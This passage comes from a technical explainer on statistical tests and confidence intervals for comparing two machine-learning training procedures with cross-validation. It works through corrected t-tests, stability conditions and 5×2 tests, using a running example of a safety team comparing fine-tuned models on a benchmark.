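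To explain why γ cannot be determined from the results, we can split the 1,000 differences into three uncorrelated parts. These are each difference's deviation from its fold's mean, each fold mean's deviation from the overall mean, and the overall mean. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix describe how much each part varies.

| Part of the results | Eigenvalue | Independent pieces of information |
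|---|---|---|
| Items around their fold's mean | λ₁ = σ² − ω | n − k = 990 |
| Fold means around the overall mean | λ₂ = σ² + (h − 1)·ω − h·γ | k − 1 = 9 |
| Overall mean | λ₃ = σ² + (h − 1)·ω + (n − h)·γ | 1 |

The team needs the variance λ₃/n, but the naive fold-based estimate has expectation λ₂/n, which differs from it by exactly γ. The team can estimate λ₁ with 990 degrees of freedom and λ₂ with nine. For λ₃ it has only one number, the overall mean, and it can't estimate from one mean how much that mean would vary across repetitions.

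In the example, the estimates of λ₁ and λ₂ are about 1,593 and 1,600 squared points. They are nearly equal, which is why the two naive standard errors agreed. But λ₂ − λ₁ equals h(ω − γ), so the agreement suggests only that ω and γ are about equal. They could both be zero, or both large enough to make the two intervals far too narrow.

Bengio and Grandvalet prove the theorem by first showing that an unbiased estimator of Var(D) would have to be a weighted sum of products of two per-item differences. If μ is the unknown true difference, the expectation of such a product is σ² + μ² for an item multiplied by itself, ω + μ² for two items in the same fold, and γ + μ² for two items in different folds. To reproduce the formula for Var(D), the total weights on these three kinds of product must be 1/n, (h − 1)/n and (n − h)/n. These weights add up to one, but they would have to add up to zero to cancel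 the μ² terms, so no unbiased estimator exists.

The team could estimate the variance without bias if it knew μ, but then it would not need an interval. If it assumes that μ is zero, as one does when testing for a difference, the unbiased estimate of the variance is D². The mean divided by its standard error is then 1 or −1 whatever the data, so the ratio cannot be used to test for a difference.

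Repeating the cross-validation with new random folds would not solve the problem, since every repetition uses the same 1,000 items. Changing k would not solve it either. With two folds, the training sets share no items, but each fold's training set is the other's test set, so γ can still be nonzero. With one item per fold, the within-fold covariance disappears, but the remaining weights still have to add up to both one and zero.

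### How large the missing part can be

Bengio and Grandvalet simulated 10-fold cross-validation to see how much each component contributes to the variance. They fitted a linear regression with 30 input variables that explained about three quarters of the variation in the outcome. The training sets ranged from 60 to 600 examples. In a harder version, 5% of the examples were outliers drawn from a distribution with 100 times the variance.

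Without outliers, γ contributed a great deal to the variance when the training sets were small. In large samples, most of the variance came from σ², because the fitted models were nearly the same whichever examples they were trained on. With outliers, γ still contributed about as much as σ² even with 600 training examples, or 20 for each coefficient. Leaving out γ can therefore produce an error about as large as the true variance. The naive interval may be safe for a training procedure whose results barely depend on the training data, but a large number of examples does not guarantee this.

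The theorem rules out only an estimator that is unbiased for every possible distribution, so a biased one may still be useful if its bias is small or tends to widen the interval. Additional data can also help. In another simulation, Bengio and Grandvalet used ten independent training sets, each with its own independent test set. This design makes γ zero, so the variance can be estimated without bias. In the running example, it would take ten separate training sets of 900 items and ten separate test sets, which few safety teams could collect.

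An easier approach is to assume a value or an upper limit for ρ. If the team were confident that the correlation between folds was at most 0.1, it could multiply the half-width of its interval by 1.45 to get coverage of at least about 95%, provided that the fold results are roughly normal. The theorem does not rule this out, because the value of ρ comes from outside the data. But the coverage then depends on the assumption about ρ, which the team cannot check using the ten fold results.

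## The corrected resampled t-test

Nadeau and Bengio proposed setting the correlation to the share of items that each split holds out for testing, which a team knows from its study design. Their corrected resampled t-test is the ordinary t-test with this correlation included in the standard error. They derived it for repeated random splits. Researchers also apply it to k-fold cross-validation, where it has less theoretical support.

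### The formula

Let J be the number of results, n₁ the number of training items behind each result and n₂ the number of test items. Dividing the formula for Var(D) by the one for E[S²], with J results in place of k folds, gives

Var(D) / E[S²] = 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)

If the team knew ρ, it could multiply S² by this factor and have an unbiased estimate of the variance. The naive interval keeps only the 1/J. Nadeau and Bengio put n₂/(n₁ + n₂) in place of ρ, which turns ρ/(1 − ρ) into n₂/n₁. The corrected interval is therefore

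D ± t · S · √(1/J + n₂/n₁)

where t still comes from Student's distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom.

In the running example, the correction raises the factor from 0.1 to 1/10 + 100/900, or 0.211. The standard error is then 4 · √0.211, or 1.84 points, the same as for any correlation of 0.1. The interval becomes about −1.2 to 7.2, which includes zero. The p-value, the probability of a lead at least this large in either direction if the procedures were equally good, rises from 0.04 to 0.14. With this spread between folds, A would have needed a lead of about 4.2 points for significance.

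The corrected interval does not shrink to zero width as the team adds splits. The table compares it with the naive interval, assuming for simplicity that random splits into 900 and 100 items keep giving a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4.

| Number of results | Naive interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 to 5.9 | −1.2 to 7.2 |
| 20 | 1.1 to 4.9 | −0.4 to 6.4 |
| 50 | 1.9 to 4.1 | 0.1 to 5.9 |
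| 100 | 2.2 to 3.8 | 0.2 to 5.8 |
| no limit | exactly 3 | 0.4 to 5.6 |

More splits can still make the difference significant here, and some of that gain is legitimate because ten random splits leave about a third of the items untested and further splits test them. Going beyond 100 splits gains almost nothing.

The degrees of freedom are less certain. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, mentions Bouckaert's argument that the theoretical number is wrong when results depend on one another, and that researchers should use a number found by experiment. This can matter in a close case: with 9 degrees of freedom instead of 99, the interval from 100 results would run from about −0.1 to 6.1 and include zero.

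### Where the assumed correlation comes from

Nadeau and Bengio derive n₂/(n₁ + n₂) by assuming that the loss on an item depends only on the item and the number of training items, not on which items the model trained on. In the example, all A models would then respond equally well to a given item, as would all B models, so each item would have one fixed difference dᵢ, whatever the split. Two results could be correlated only if their test sets shared items.

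Each result is an average of n₂ differences, so its variance is σ²/n₂. Two random test sets of n₂ items, drawn from the same n, share n₂²/n items on average, which is 10 in the example. Each shared item adds σ²/n₂² to the covariance, so the covariance is σ²/n. Dividing this by the variance σ²/n₂ gives a correlation of n₂/n, or 0.1.

Strictly speaking, the premise is false for any procedure that learns from its data, and the true correlation can be lower or higher than the premise implies. It is lower if models trained on different items also fail on different test items, because sharing a test item then makes two results less similar. It is higher if the training items that two splits share happen to favour A, because they raise both results. Nadeau and Bengio therefore say that their variance estimate may be too large or too small.

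Eve and colleagues have evidence on the first of these departures. They held out a fifth of the items in each split. Under the premise, averaging any number of such splits is equivalent to at most one test set five times as large. In their simulations, 200 splits were equivalent to a test set 4.8 times as large for ridge regression and 4.9 times for ExtraTrees, an ensemble of decision trees. But the figure was 10 times for a small neural network and 15 times for a regression on randomly drawn features. These last two methods draw new random weights or features at every fit, so their errors fall on different items each time.

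These figures suggest that, for neural networks, shared test items account for much less correlation than Nadeau and Bengio's formula assumes. They do not show that the correction is too large overall, because they concern one algorithm's score rather than a difference, and they were computed after subtracting each model's true score, which removes the variation in model quality between training sets.

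### Plain k-fold cross-validation

In plain k-fold cross-validation each item is in exactly one test set, so no two results share a test item. Under the premise, their correlation would be zero instead of 0.1. The naive interval would then be correct, and the corrected interval would be 1.45 times as wide as it should be.

The two terms of the factor mean different things in the two designs. With many random splits, n₂/n₁ covers the variance from the team's draw of 1,000 items, and 1/J covers the extra noise from testing on only some of them at a time. With ten disjoint folds, S²/10 already estimates σ²/n, the full variance from drawing test items, so adding n₂/n₁ counts that variance twice.

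Corani and Benavoli (2015), in *A Bayesian approach for comparing cross-validated algorithms on multiple data sets*, say the correction models the correlation caused by overlapping training sets, but its derivation leaves out the effect of training data. They point out that the derivation assumes overlapping test sets. To support using the correction with standard cross-validation, they cite experiments by Bouckaert (2003) as showing that it is effective there too.

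The correction is therefore a rule of thumb for k-fold cross-validation. It replaces the naive variance factor of 1/k with 1/k + 1/(k − 1), which slightly more than doubles the variance for any usual number of folds. The interval becomes 50% wider with five folds, 45% wider with ten and 43% wider with twenty. These percentages are the same for a probe that hardly changes between training sets and for a fine-tuning procedure that sometimes fails.

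There are still good reasons to use the correction. If between-fold covariance was the only cause of the excess false positives, it would have brought the 10-fold t-test's false positive rate below 5% in all four of Yang and colleagues' comparisons with real training. Doubling the naive variance would also have been roughly right in Bengio and Grandvalet's simulation with outliers. No theorem guarantees that fine-tuned language models fall in the same range. But the only alternative that needs no further assumptions or runs is to set the correlation to zero, and zero was too low in all of these experiments.

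The correction also costs nothing. The team has the ten differences already and only has to change one number in the formula.

Repeating the 10-fold procedure with new random folds brings the design closer to the derivation. Corani and Benavoli report that ten runs of ten folds are usually recommended, so J equals 100. They add that test sets from different runs overlap, and that they know of no method that represents this additional correlation. But the original derivation does describe overlapping test sets. Under its premise, the corrected interval is only about 5% too wide for ten runs of ten folds, compared with 45% for a single run. However, the team in the example would have to fine-tune 200 models instead of 20.

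### How well the assumed correlation fits

Nadeau and Bengio's first published simulations used letter recognition data to compare a decision tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier that they had handicapped to the same accuracy. They drew 500 data sets of 300 examples from a pool of 20,000. They split each data set 15 times, using 150 examples for training and 30 for testing and leaving out the other 120, so that every test in the comparison concerned models trained on 150 examples. Unlike the uncorrected test, the corrected test had a false positive rate that was either not significantly above the nominal 10% or only barely significantly above it.

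Their full 2003 study covers three problems: regression and classification on simulated data, and letter recognition on real data. With 90% of the items used for training and 10% for testing, the formula assumes a correlation of 0.1. The correlation they measured for the difference between two algorithms was between about 0.05 and 0.11. The corrected test's false positive rate at this split was usually at or slightly below the intended level.

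By the variance formula, a test with ten results and a nominal rate of 5% would give about 2.6% false positives if the true correlation were 0.05 and about 5.5% if it were 0.11. An error of this size in the guessed correlation therefore does little harm, particularly since the false positive rate is below 5% over most of that range.

The guess is much worse when each test set contains half of the items. The formula then assumes a correlation of 0.5, but the measured values were well below that. The factor for ten results becomes 1/10 + 1, or 1.1. If the true correlation were 0.2, the right factor would be 0.35, and the corrected interval would be almost 1.8 times as wide as necessary. A team that uses the correction should therefore keep its test sets small relative to its training sets, as the running example does.

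All of these measurements come from random splits, the design for which Nadeau and Bengio derived the correction. They support the correction in that design but provide little evidence about plain k-fold cross-validation, where the correlation has other sources.

### How much depends on the random division

Two people who analyse the same items with the same test can reach different conclusions, even if the test has the right false positive rate. Bouckaert and Frank (2004), in *Evaluating the replicability of significance tests for comparing learning algorithms*, say that a test has low replicability if its outcome depends strongly on how the data are randomly partitioned. They measured the replicability of several popular tests, using standard learning algorithms and benchmark data sets. Demšar reports that they were dissatisfied with Dietterich's test, which is based on five repetitions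 of two-fold cross-validation, and chose the corrected resampled t-test.

The running example shows how large the problem can be with only ten results. Suppose the team repeatedly divided its 1,000 items into new folds, and A's lead stayed at 3 points while the standard deviation of the fold differences varied by chance around 4. The naive interval would exclude zero in about 64% of the divisions, so two analysts using different random folds would disagree about significance 46% of the time. The corrected interval would exclude zero in about 14% of divisions, and the analysts would disagree 24% of the time. In practice, the lead would vary too, because each division requires new training runs.

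The corrected test does better here partly because the result is now further from the threshold. A result close to the corrected threshold would be just as fragile. Using more splits is more dependable because it makes the standard deviation more stable. If the team can run only ten, it should choose one random division before training anything. Otherwise it could redraw the folds until the interval excluded zero, which at a one-in-seven chance per draw would take about seven draws on average.

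### The Bayesian version

Corani and Benavoli use the same formula to calculate the probability that one procedure is better. They treat the J differences as draws from a normal distribution with a common mean μ, a common variance and the same correlation ρ between every pair. They first try to estimate all three quantities by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the data most probable. The estimate of ρ is zero for every data set, even when the true correlation is large, so this method always gives the naive interval.

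They therefore fix ρ at n₂/(n₁ + n₂), as Nadeau and Bengio do. With a prior that favours no value of μ, the posterior distribution of μ is a Student distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom, centred on D, with a scale of S · √(1/J + n₂/n₁). In the example, the central 95% of the posterior runs from −1.2 to 7.2, the same as the corrected confidence interval, but here μ has a 95% probability of lying in that range. The probability that A has the higher expected score is 93%, where the naive formula would give 98%.

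For a safety decision, this can be more useful than a result of "not significant". If the team wants to replace A with B and would accept a loss of up to 5 points, it can read off the probability of a larger loss, which is about 15%. However, these probabilities depend on the assumed correlation and on the prior. A team with good reason to expect only small differences between its fine-tuning methods should use a prior that reflects this, which would move the posterior closer to zero.

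Corani and Benavoli developed the method to combine results from several data sets. They treat each data set as a biased coin, whose bias is the posterior probability that the first procedure is better there, and compute the probability that it is better on more than half of them. If A had a 93% probability of being better on one benchmark, 80% on another and 60% on a third, it would have an 89% probability of being better on at least two of the three. In simulations with 50 data sets and no true difference, the test's false positive rate stayed below 5%.

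The calculation assumes that the data sets are independent, which is doubtful for safety benchmarks. If the team tested the same fine-tuned models on all three, one lucky set of training runs would help A on every benchmark. As Corani and Benavoli acknowledge, the result also applies only to the benchmarks in the study, not to the wider population they came from.

### Why the test misses real differences

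Eve and colleagues examined how often the corrected test detects known differences. They compared three image-recognition networks in pairs on lymph node scans, using five training set sizes, for a total of 15 comparisons. Their studies ranged from 30 to 800 images. They repeated each study 50 times with up to 20 random splits, holding out a fifth of the images each time. To determine which differences were real, they scored the models on about 245,000 further images and found a significant difference in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

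In nine of those 14 comparisons, the corrected test with 20 splits detected the difference in none of the 50 repetitions. Only two comparisons, both from the largest studies and with true differences of about 4 points, reached a detection rate of about 30%.

With 300 images, the average over 20 splits correctly put MobileNetV2, which was 3.4 points more accurate, ahead of WideResNet101 in all 50 repetitions, but the difference was not significant in any of them. This is hard to explain unless the corrected standard error was too large. If the average had more than about a 6% chance of getting the direction wrong, 50 correct results out of 50 would be unlikely. Even at 6%, if the estimates roughly follow a normal distribution, a test with the right standard error would have detected the difference in about 30% of repetitions. The correlation of 0.2 that the formula assumes for this design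 was probably too high for these networks.

Eve and colleagues also checked the false positive rate by comparing each network with itself, using a different group of splits for each of the two sets of scores. The test rejected in at most 8% of repetitions with two splits per group and at most 6% with three to ten. The averages over networks and sizes were below 3%. Eve and colleagues consider these rates consistent with the nominal 5%.

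But this check can't show that the correction is the right size. Both groups of splits come from the same images, so any luck in the choice of images shifts both scores equally and cancels in the difference. The differences are then uncorrelated, and even the naive t-test would have a false positive rate of about 5%. The corrected test should reject less often, and with ten splits per group the formula gives a rate of about 0.2%. A harder check would compare two different procedures with the same expected score, as both Dietterich and Yang et al. did.

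Adding splits does not solve the problem of low power. As J grows, 1/J disappears from the factor, and the t statistic approaches

D / (S · √(n₂/n₁))

instead of growing with √J as in the naive test. When a study holds out a fifth of its items, this limit is 2 · D/S. Even with unlimited splits, the average lead has to be about as large as the standard deviation of the individual results before it counts as significant. In the image study, detection rates rose until about five to ten splits, where they rose at all, and then only fluctuated.

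Smaller test sets do not increase power either. They reduce n₂/n₁, but they also make each result noisier, which increases S. Under Nadeau and Bengio's premise, these effects cancel exactly, and the limit depends only on the true difference, the spread between items and the number of items. A team that wants more power has to collect more items or find a better estimate of the correlation.

In the running example, ten-fold cross-validation would need about 3,700 items for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 3 points if the corrected standard error is right, compared with about 1,800 if the naive one is. The wider interval also makes it harder to show that a procedure is safe enough. With the team's 1,000 items, the corrected 90% interval for B minus A runs from −6.4 to 0.4, so the team could declare B non-inferior only if it was willing to accept a loss of more than 6.4 points.

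## When a simple interval is valid despite the overlap

If the target is the difference in k-fold test error, the item-based naive interval can be valid without the widening that the corrected t-test applies to allow for correlated folds. Austern and Zhou (2020), in *Asymptotics of Cross-Validation*, proved this for large samples and for training procedures whose results depend little on any single training item. Later that year, *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* proved it under weaker conditions. These conditions are often reasonable for one procedure's score, but they can fail for the difference between two similar procedures' scores.

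### The central limit theorem

Write θ for the difference in k-fold test error, the average true lead of the ten A models over the ten B models. As the number of items n grows, the distribution of

√n · (D − θ) / τ

approaches a standard normal distribution. To define τ², imagine training A and B on many different sets of 900 items and averaging, for each test item, the difference between their scores. Some items favour A on average and others favour B, and τ² is the variance of these averages from item to item.

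The team can estimate τ² from a single cross-validation. The within-fold estimator is the average of the variances inside the k folds, where h is the number of items in a fold:

within-fold: (1/k) Σⱼ [ Σ (dᵢ − Dⱼ)² / (h − 1) ], with the inner sum over the items in fold j

The all-pairs estimator uses deviations from the overall mean instead:

all-pairs: Σ (dᵢ − D)² / n

If the procedures are stable enough, the ratio of either estimate to τ² approaches one. The interval D ± 1.96 · τ̂ / √n, where τ̂² is either estimate, then has 95% coverage in the limit. The all-pairs estimator needs a slightly stronger condition, but it also works for leave-one-out cross-validation, where each fold has only one item and therefore no within-fold variance.

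The all-pairs interval is the same as the item-based naive interval, except that its variance estimate divides by n instead of n − 1. In the example, the two variance estimates are 1,593 and 1,591 squared points, and both give the interval from about 0.5 to 5.5 points. The theorem's contribution is the conditions under which the familiar formula is valid.

### Why the overlap stops mattering

Let eᵢ be the difference on item i minus the true lead of the pair of models that answered it. Then D − θ is the average of the 1,000 values eᵢ. For any given pair of models, e averages zero over new test items.

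Two items in the same fold are independent draws that the same models answer, so their values of e are uncorrelated. When items i and j are in different folds, each helped to train the models that answered the other. Suppose item j had no influence on eᵢ. If we varied item j and held everything else fixed, eᵢ would stay the same and eⱼ would average to zero, so their covariance would be zero. The same is true if item i has no influence on eⱼ.

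The covariance between eᵢ and eⱼ is therefore nonzero only if item j affects eᵢ and item i affects eⱼ. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) uses this in a short proof of the theorem. The covariance equals the average product of how much eᵢ changes when a new item replaces item j and how much eⱼ changes when a new item replaces item i. If both changes are small, the covariance is very small.

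Loss stability is the mean squared size of such a change:

δ² = E[ (e(Z; T) − e(Z; T′))² ]

Here T and T′ are training sets that differ in one item, and Z is a test item outside both. Replacing a training item does not add to δ² if it improves A equally on every test item, because e excludes the models' true lead.

None of the covariances can exceed δ². Each item has m = 900 partners in other folds, which is also the number of training items, so

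n · Var(D − θ) ≤ λ₁ + m · δ²

where λ₁ is the expectation of the within-fold estimator and is at least τ². The overlap does little harm if m · δ² is small compared with the variance between items. Relative stability is the condition that

r = m · δ² / τ²

approaches zero as the training set grows. The true variance exceeds the average within-fold estimate by a factor of at most 1 + r.

For scores that are either right or wrong, a small r is a strict requirement. Suppose replacing one of the 900 training items changed the difference between A and B on one test item in 10,000. With right counted as 1 and wrong as 0, m · δ² would be about 0.09, compared with a λ₁ of about 0.16. The true standard error could then be up to 25% larger than the estimate, which is enough for the interval to include zero. This is the worst case, in which all 900,000 covariances are positive and as large as possible,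 but many could be close to zero or negative.

*Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* shows that a weaker condition is enough when the number of folds is fixed, for example at ten. As m grows, the difference on each item must depend less and less, relative to τ², on which training set the team drew. The weaker condition helps with right-or-wrong scores. Replacing one training item might shift a classifier's boundary between harmful and benign by an amount proportional to 1/m, which changes the result on roughly 1/m of all test items. m · δ² then stays constant instead of shrinking. But classifiers trained on different data still agree on more and more items as m grows, so the ten-fold interval remains valid in the limit.

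Austern and Zhou's conditions are stricter. They also limit the combined effect of replacing two training items, and they require that the order of the training items make no difference. Stochastic gradient descent, the family of methods behind most fine-tuning, processes items in sequence and usually violates the order requirement, which the later theorem does not impose.

### How the theorem fits with the impossibility result

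The central limit theorem does not contradict Bengio and Grandvalet's proof that Var(D) has no unbiased estimator, because the theorem describes how far D varies around θ rather than around the expected score.

*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) distinguishes each item's role in testing some models from its role in training others. If the 1,000 items happen to be good training data for A, both D and θ rise, so D − θ hardly changes. An interval for θ can therefore ignore this kind of luck, which the team cannot measure from one cross-validation. The rest is mainly λ₁, which the team can estimate well.

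The guarantee is also weaker than the one that Bengio and Grandvalet ruled out, because the error disappears only as n grows, and only for stable procedures. The team cannot use the theorem to determine whether 1,000 items are enough. Intervals with finite-sample guarantees exist, but they can be too wide to be useful. In a ridge regression experiment in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, the narrowest interval with such a guarantee was 91 times as wide as the widest one from the central limit theorem.

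The same interval also covers the difference in expected score if replacing one training item changes the models' true score by much less than τ/m, which is about 0.04 points in the example. According to Lei, the two targets then effectively coincide. This condition is most plausible when a procedure minimises the same loss that later scores it, because near the minimum a small change to the model barely affects its average loss. Fine-tuning usually minimises a loss on the wording of the training responses, while the benchmark counts items handled correctly, so this argument does not apply there. Austern and Zhou show that the variance around the expected score generally has two more terms, one for the effect of the training data on the models' true scores and one for the covariance between an item's two roles, as training data and as test data.

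The interval may also miss the score of a model trained on all 1,000 items. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2024), in *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?*, proved that for some slow-learning methods its coverage of that score stays below the nominal level however large the sample. This happens because the models in cross-validation train on fewer items, which biases the estimate. Stable methods can have this bias too. Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2023), in *On the bias of K-fold cross validation with stable learners*, constructed stable regressions for which the ten-fold cross-validation estimate of the full-data model's squared error is off by about 0.2, even in very large samples. In a comparison, the bias cancels to the extent that both procedures benefit equally from the extra items.

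### Experiments with stable and less stable procedures

*Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* tested the interval on particle physics and flight delay data, using random forests, neural networks, and logistic or ridge regression. The researchers drew 500 data sets at each of several sizes between 700 and 11,000 observations and ran ten-fold cross-validation on each. For single procedures, the interval covered the k-fold test error close to 95% of the time, even with 700 observations. In the examples they present in detail, it was also narrower than every alternative with adequate coverage.

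In comparisons of two procedures, the false positive rate was below 5%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because these were one-sided tests of whether the usually worse procedure was better, and false positives are rarer in such tests than when the procedures are tied. Yang and colleagues compared tied procedures and found rates above 5% for a similar item-based test. This does not contradict the theorem, because those procedures were tied in expected score.

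The researchers had deliberately chosen stable settings, with shallow trees and strong regularisation, which penalises complicated fits. With deeper trees and weaker regularisation, the false positive rate rose above 5% for every test except the one based on a single split. The intervals for each procedure's own score were still accurate, because the variance between items, τ², is much larger for a single score than for a difference. The same δ² can therefore be negligible for a single score but too large for a comparison.

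### Two similar procedures can make an unstable comparison

Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026) proved in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* that this problem can persist at any sample size, even in the favourable setting of linear regression with independent, normally distributed inputs and noise.

One of their two methods, soft-thresholding, estimates the coefficients by ordinary least squares, then moves each one towards zero by λ/m, where λ is a penalty the researcher chooses. Any coefficient whose absolute value is smaller than λ/m becomes zero. The other method is the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and behaves much like soft-thresholding in this setting.

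The comparison is between two versions of the same method whose penalties differ by a constant. The penalties grow with the number of training examples m, but no faster than √m. At least one of the true coefficients is zero. The table shows how fast the quantities change with m when the penalty is of order √m. The first two rows come from theorems, and δ² and r in the last two come from simulations.

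| What is scored | Variance between items, τ² | Loss stability, δ² | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| One soft-thresholding fit | constant | 1/m² | 1/m |
| Difference between two soft-thresholding fits, some true coefficients zero | 1/m² | at least 1/m^2.5 | at least √m |
| Difference between two soft-thresholding fits, no true coefficient zero | 1/m² | 1/m⁴ | 1/m |
| Difference between two ridge regressions | 1/m² | 1/m⁴ | 1/m |

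For the difference between two fits with some zero coefficients, r grows with the sample size instead of shrinking, because the variance of the difference falls faster than its instability as the two fits become more alike. The same growth has been proved for the Lasso.

The threshold explains why. When a true coefficient is far from zero, both versions shrink its estimate, one slightly more than the other, and the gap between them is the same for almost any training set. When a true coefficient is zero, its estimate is noise of size about 1/√m, the same order as the threshold. The two versions then differ by an amount of order 1/m if the estimate is above both thresholds, and agree if it is below both. Replacing one training example moves the estimate by about 1/m, which carries it across a threshold with probability about 1/√m. The mean squared change in the gap is therefore about 1/√m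 times 1/m², or 1/m^2.5.

These changes have no lasting effect on τ². A noise estimate is as likely to be positive as negative, so its effect on the difference averages out over training sets. The weaker condition for ten folds fails for the same reason. The part of the difference that depends on the training data does not shrink relative to τ².

Bayle and colleagues simulated a regression with coefficients of 3, 1, −5, 3 and six zeros, and noise with a standard deviation of 10. They used ten folds, between 100 and 100,000 observations, and Lasso penalties of √m and √m + 1. For a single Lasso fit, intervals based on the exact value of τ had accurate coverage at the largest sample size. For the difference between two Lasso fits, these intervals covered the k-fold test error far less often than intended.

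The interval was still too narrow when τ² was estimated from the data. In the soft-thresholding comparison, the within-fold estimate was larger than τ² but smaller than the true variance. The errors D − θ looked normally distributed, so the shape of their distribution would not have revealed the problem. The same happened with the Lasso when a separate cross-validation inside each training set chose the penalty, which is common in practice.

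The stable cases in the table show that similarity alone is not the cause. Ridge regression shrinks coefficients smoothly and never sets them to zero, so a small change in the training data cannot drop a coefficient from the model or add one. Soft-thresholding can set coefficients to zero, but when no true coefficient is zero, a large sample keeps the estimates far from the threshold where this happens.

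Lei reaches a related conclusion for regressions that keep only a limited number of terms. The comparison meets the sufficient conditions for stability if both regressions have fewer terms than would be optimal, or if one has slightly more and the other is much simpler. Two regressions of similar size meet the conditions only if both are well below the optimum. The conditions fail if both have at least the optimal number of terms, so a comparison of two flexible methods is the hardest to justify.

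Bayle and colleagues expect the problem to affect other machine-learning methods, but they make no claim about any particular one. They also leave open whether relative instability always makes the interval invalid, and which easily checked conditions would guarantee a stable comparison. They advise verifying relative stability before using the interval, even if each procedure is stable by itself.

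### Combining two separate intervals

There is a fallback that does not require a stable comparison. The team computes a 97.5% interval for each procedure's own score and takes the most extreme differences that the two intervals allow. If A's interval runs from L_A to U_A and B's from L_B to U_B, the combined interval is

L_A − U_B to U_A − L_B

The combined interval can miss the true difference only if at least one of the separate intervals misses its own target. Each does so 2.5% of the time, so the combined interval misses at most 5% of the time. Bayle and colleagues point out that this requires only that both separate intervals be valid, which they are if each procedure is stable by itself.

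In the running example, the standard errors of A's and B's scores are 1.05 and 1.14 points, and the multiplier for a 97.5% interval is 2.24.

| | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| A's score, 97.5% | 87.5 | 85.2 to 89.8 |
| B's score, 97.5% | 84.5 | 81.9 to 87.1 |
| Difference, combined, at least 95% | 3.0 | −1.9 to 7.9 |
| Difference, item-based, 95% | 3.0 | 0.5 to 5.5 |

The combined interval is twice as wide as the item-based one and includes zero. It is even wider than the corrected t-interval, although it still covers only the k-fold test error. Model A would have needed to lead by about 4.9 points for the difference to be significant.

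Most of the extra width comes from giving up the pairing, since the combined interval allows for A's score being too high while B's is too low. If the comparison is stable, its coverage is about 99.99%, far more than the team asked for.

A non-inferiority test requires only a lower limit for B and an upper limit for A, so the team can use a multiplier of 1.96. At an error rate of 5%, the team could then rule out a loss of more than 7.3 points from replacing A with B. The same limit was 5.1 points in the paired calculation and 6.4 in the corrected one.

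The combined interval loses the most precision in the comparisons that most need it as a fallback. Suppose the team compares A with a variant that scores 86.9%, and the two disagree on only 20 of the 1,000 items. The paired, item-based interval for the difference is 0.6 ± 0.9 points, while the combined interval is 0.6 ± 4.7 points. Only the paired interval narrows as the procedures become more alike. In the soft-thresholding simulation, the combined interval was several orders of magnitude wider than the simple one.

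### Two fine-tunes that differ in one setting

Safety teams often compare two versions of the same fine-tuning method that differ only in one setting, such as the learning rate or the share of refusals in the training data. No theorem shows whether such comparisons are relatively stable. Known stability results for stochastic gradient descent apply to a single procedure, usually with a smooth loss, and the results for soft-thresholding and the Lasso apply to linear regression.

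One concern is that τ² may be small even when two versions of a model disagree in every run, much as with the zero coefficients in soft-thresholding. A small change of setting may alter a model's parameters smoothly, as in ridge regression, but a benchmark then scores each response as right or wrong. On a borderline request, a slight change in the model can turn a refusal into an answer. If the two versions disagree mainly on borderline requests, and a different training set would have produced disagreements on different ones, most of these disagreements average out over training sets, which makes τ² small.

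For the variant that disagrees with A on 20 items, the true standard error could be up to 2.3 times the estimate if replacing one training item still altered the difference on one test item in 10,000. For A and B, it could be up to 1.25 times the estimate. To keep the ratio at 1.25 for the variant, the share of altered items would have to fall eightfold, in line with the number of disagreements. This may well happen, because a new training item often changes both versions in the same way without changing their difference, but the team cannot assume it.

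The simple interval is therefore easier to defend for two clearly different methods than for two settings of one method. A team that only needs to choose between two finished models for release can avoid the problem by testing both on new items, which doesn't require stability. If the models disagree on 2% of items, the team would need about 4,400 new items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.6 points.

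## Other intervals, and a check on your own data

The corrected t-interval covers the difference in expected score only if its assumed correlation is about right. Several other procedures are designed to measure the missing variance. Most of them need results that share few or no items, so the team has to train on fewer items, do many more training runs or collect more data.

### Five rounds of two-fold cross-validation

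Dietterich's 5×2 t-test takes no more training runs than ten-fold cross-validation. The team divides its 1,000 items at random into two halves, trains A and B on each half and scores them on the other. It does this five times with new divisions, which makes 20 fine-tuning runs. Write Dᵣ₁ and Dᵣ₂ for the two differences in round r. Each round gives a rough estimate of the variance of a single difference, and the interval uses the average of the five:

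sᵣ² = (Dᵣ₁ − Dᵣ₂)² / 2

interval: D₁₁ ± 2.571 · √[(s₁² + … + s₅²) / 5]

The multiplier comes from Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The interval is centred on the first of the ten differences rather than on their mean, because the variance of the mean depends on the covariance between rounds, which the team cannot estimate, while sᵣ² directly estimates the variance of a single difference. Any remaining bias is probably small, since Yang and colleagues measured correlations around zero between the two halves of a round.

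If the random choice of items were the only source of variation, a difference measured on 500 items would have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. With a first difference of 3 points, the interval would be 3 ± 4.6, slightly wider than the corrected interval.

In Dietterich's experiments with real training, the test's false positive rate stayed at or below 5%. However, its conclusion depends on which half happens to come first. If two analysts had the same ten differences in different orders, one could centre the interval on 1 point and the other on 5 points, and only the second would report a significant lead.

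Alpaydin proposed a combined F test in 1999 to remove this dependence. It uses all ten differences:

F = (sum of the ten squared differences) / [2 · (s₁² + … + s₅²)]

The difference is significant at the 5% level if F exceeds 4.74, the 95th percentile of the F distribution with 10 and 5 degrees of freedom. That distribution is only approximate here because the ten differences are not independent. In Alpaydin's simulations, the F test had fewer false positives and more power than the t version. In the example, if the lead averaged 3 points in every round, F would be about 3.3 and the interval would be about 3 ± 3.7, which includes zero.

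Both versions estimate what the procedures achieve with 500 training items, not 900. If A needs more data than B to show its advantage, the result can be misleading. For a random forest, Iyengar and colleagues found that two-fold and five-fold cross-validation had larger biases and clearly lower coverage than leave-one-out cross-validation, especially in large samples. Part of such a bias can cancel when two procedures are compared.

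### Measuring the variance on separate halves

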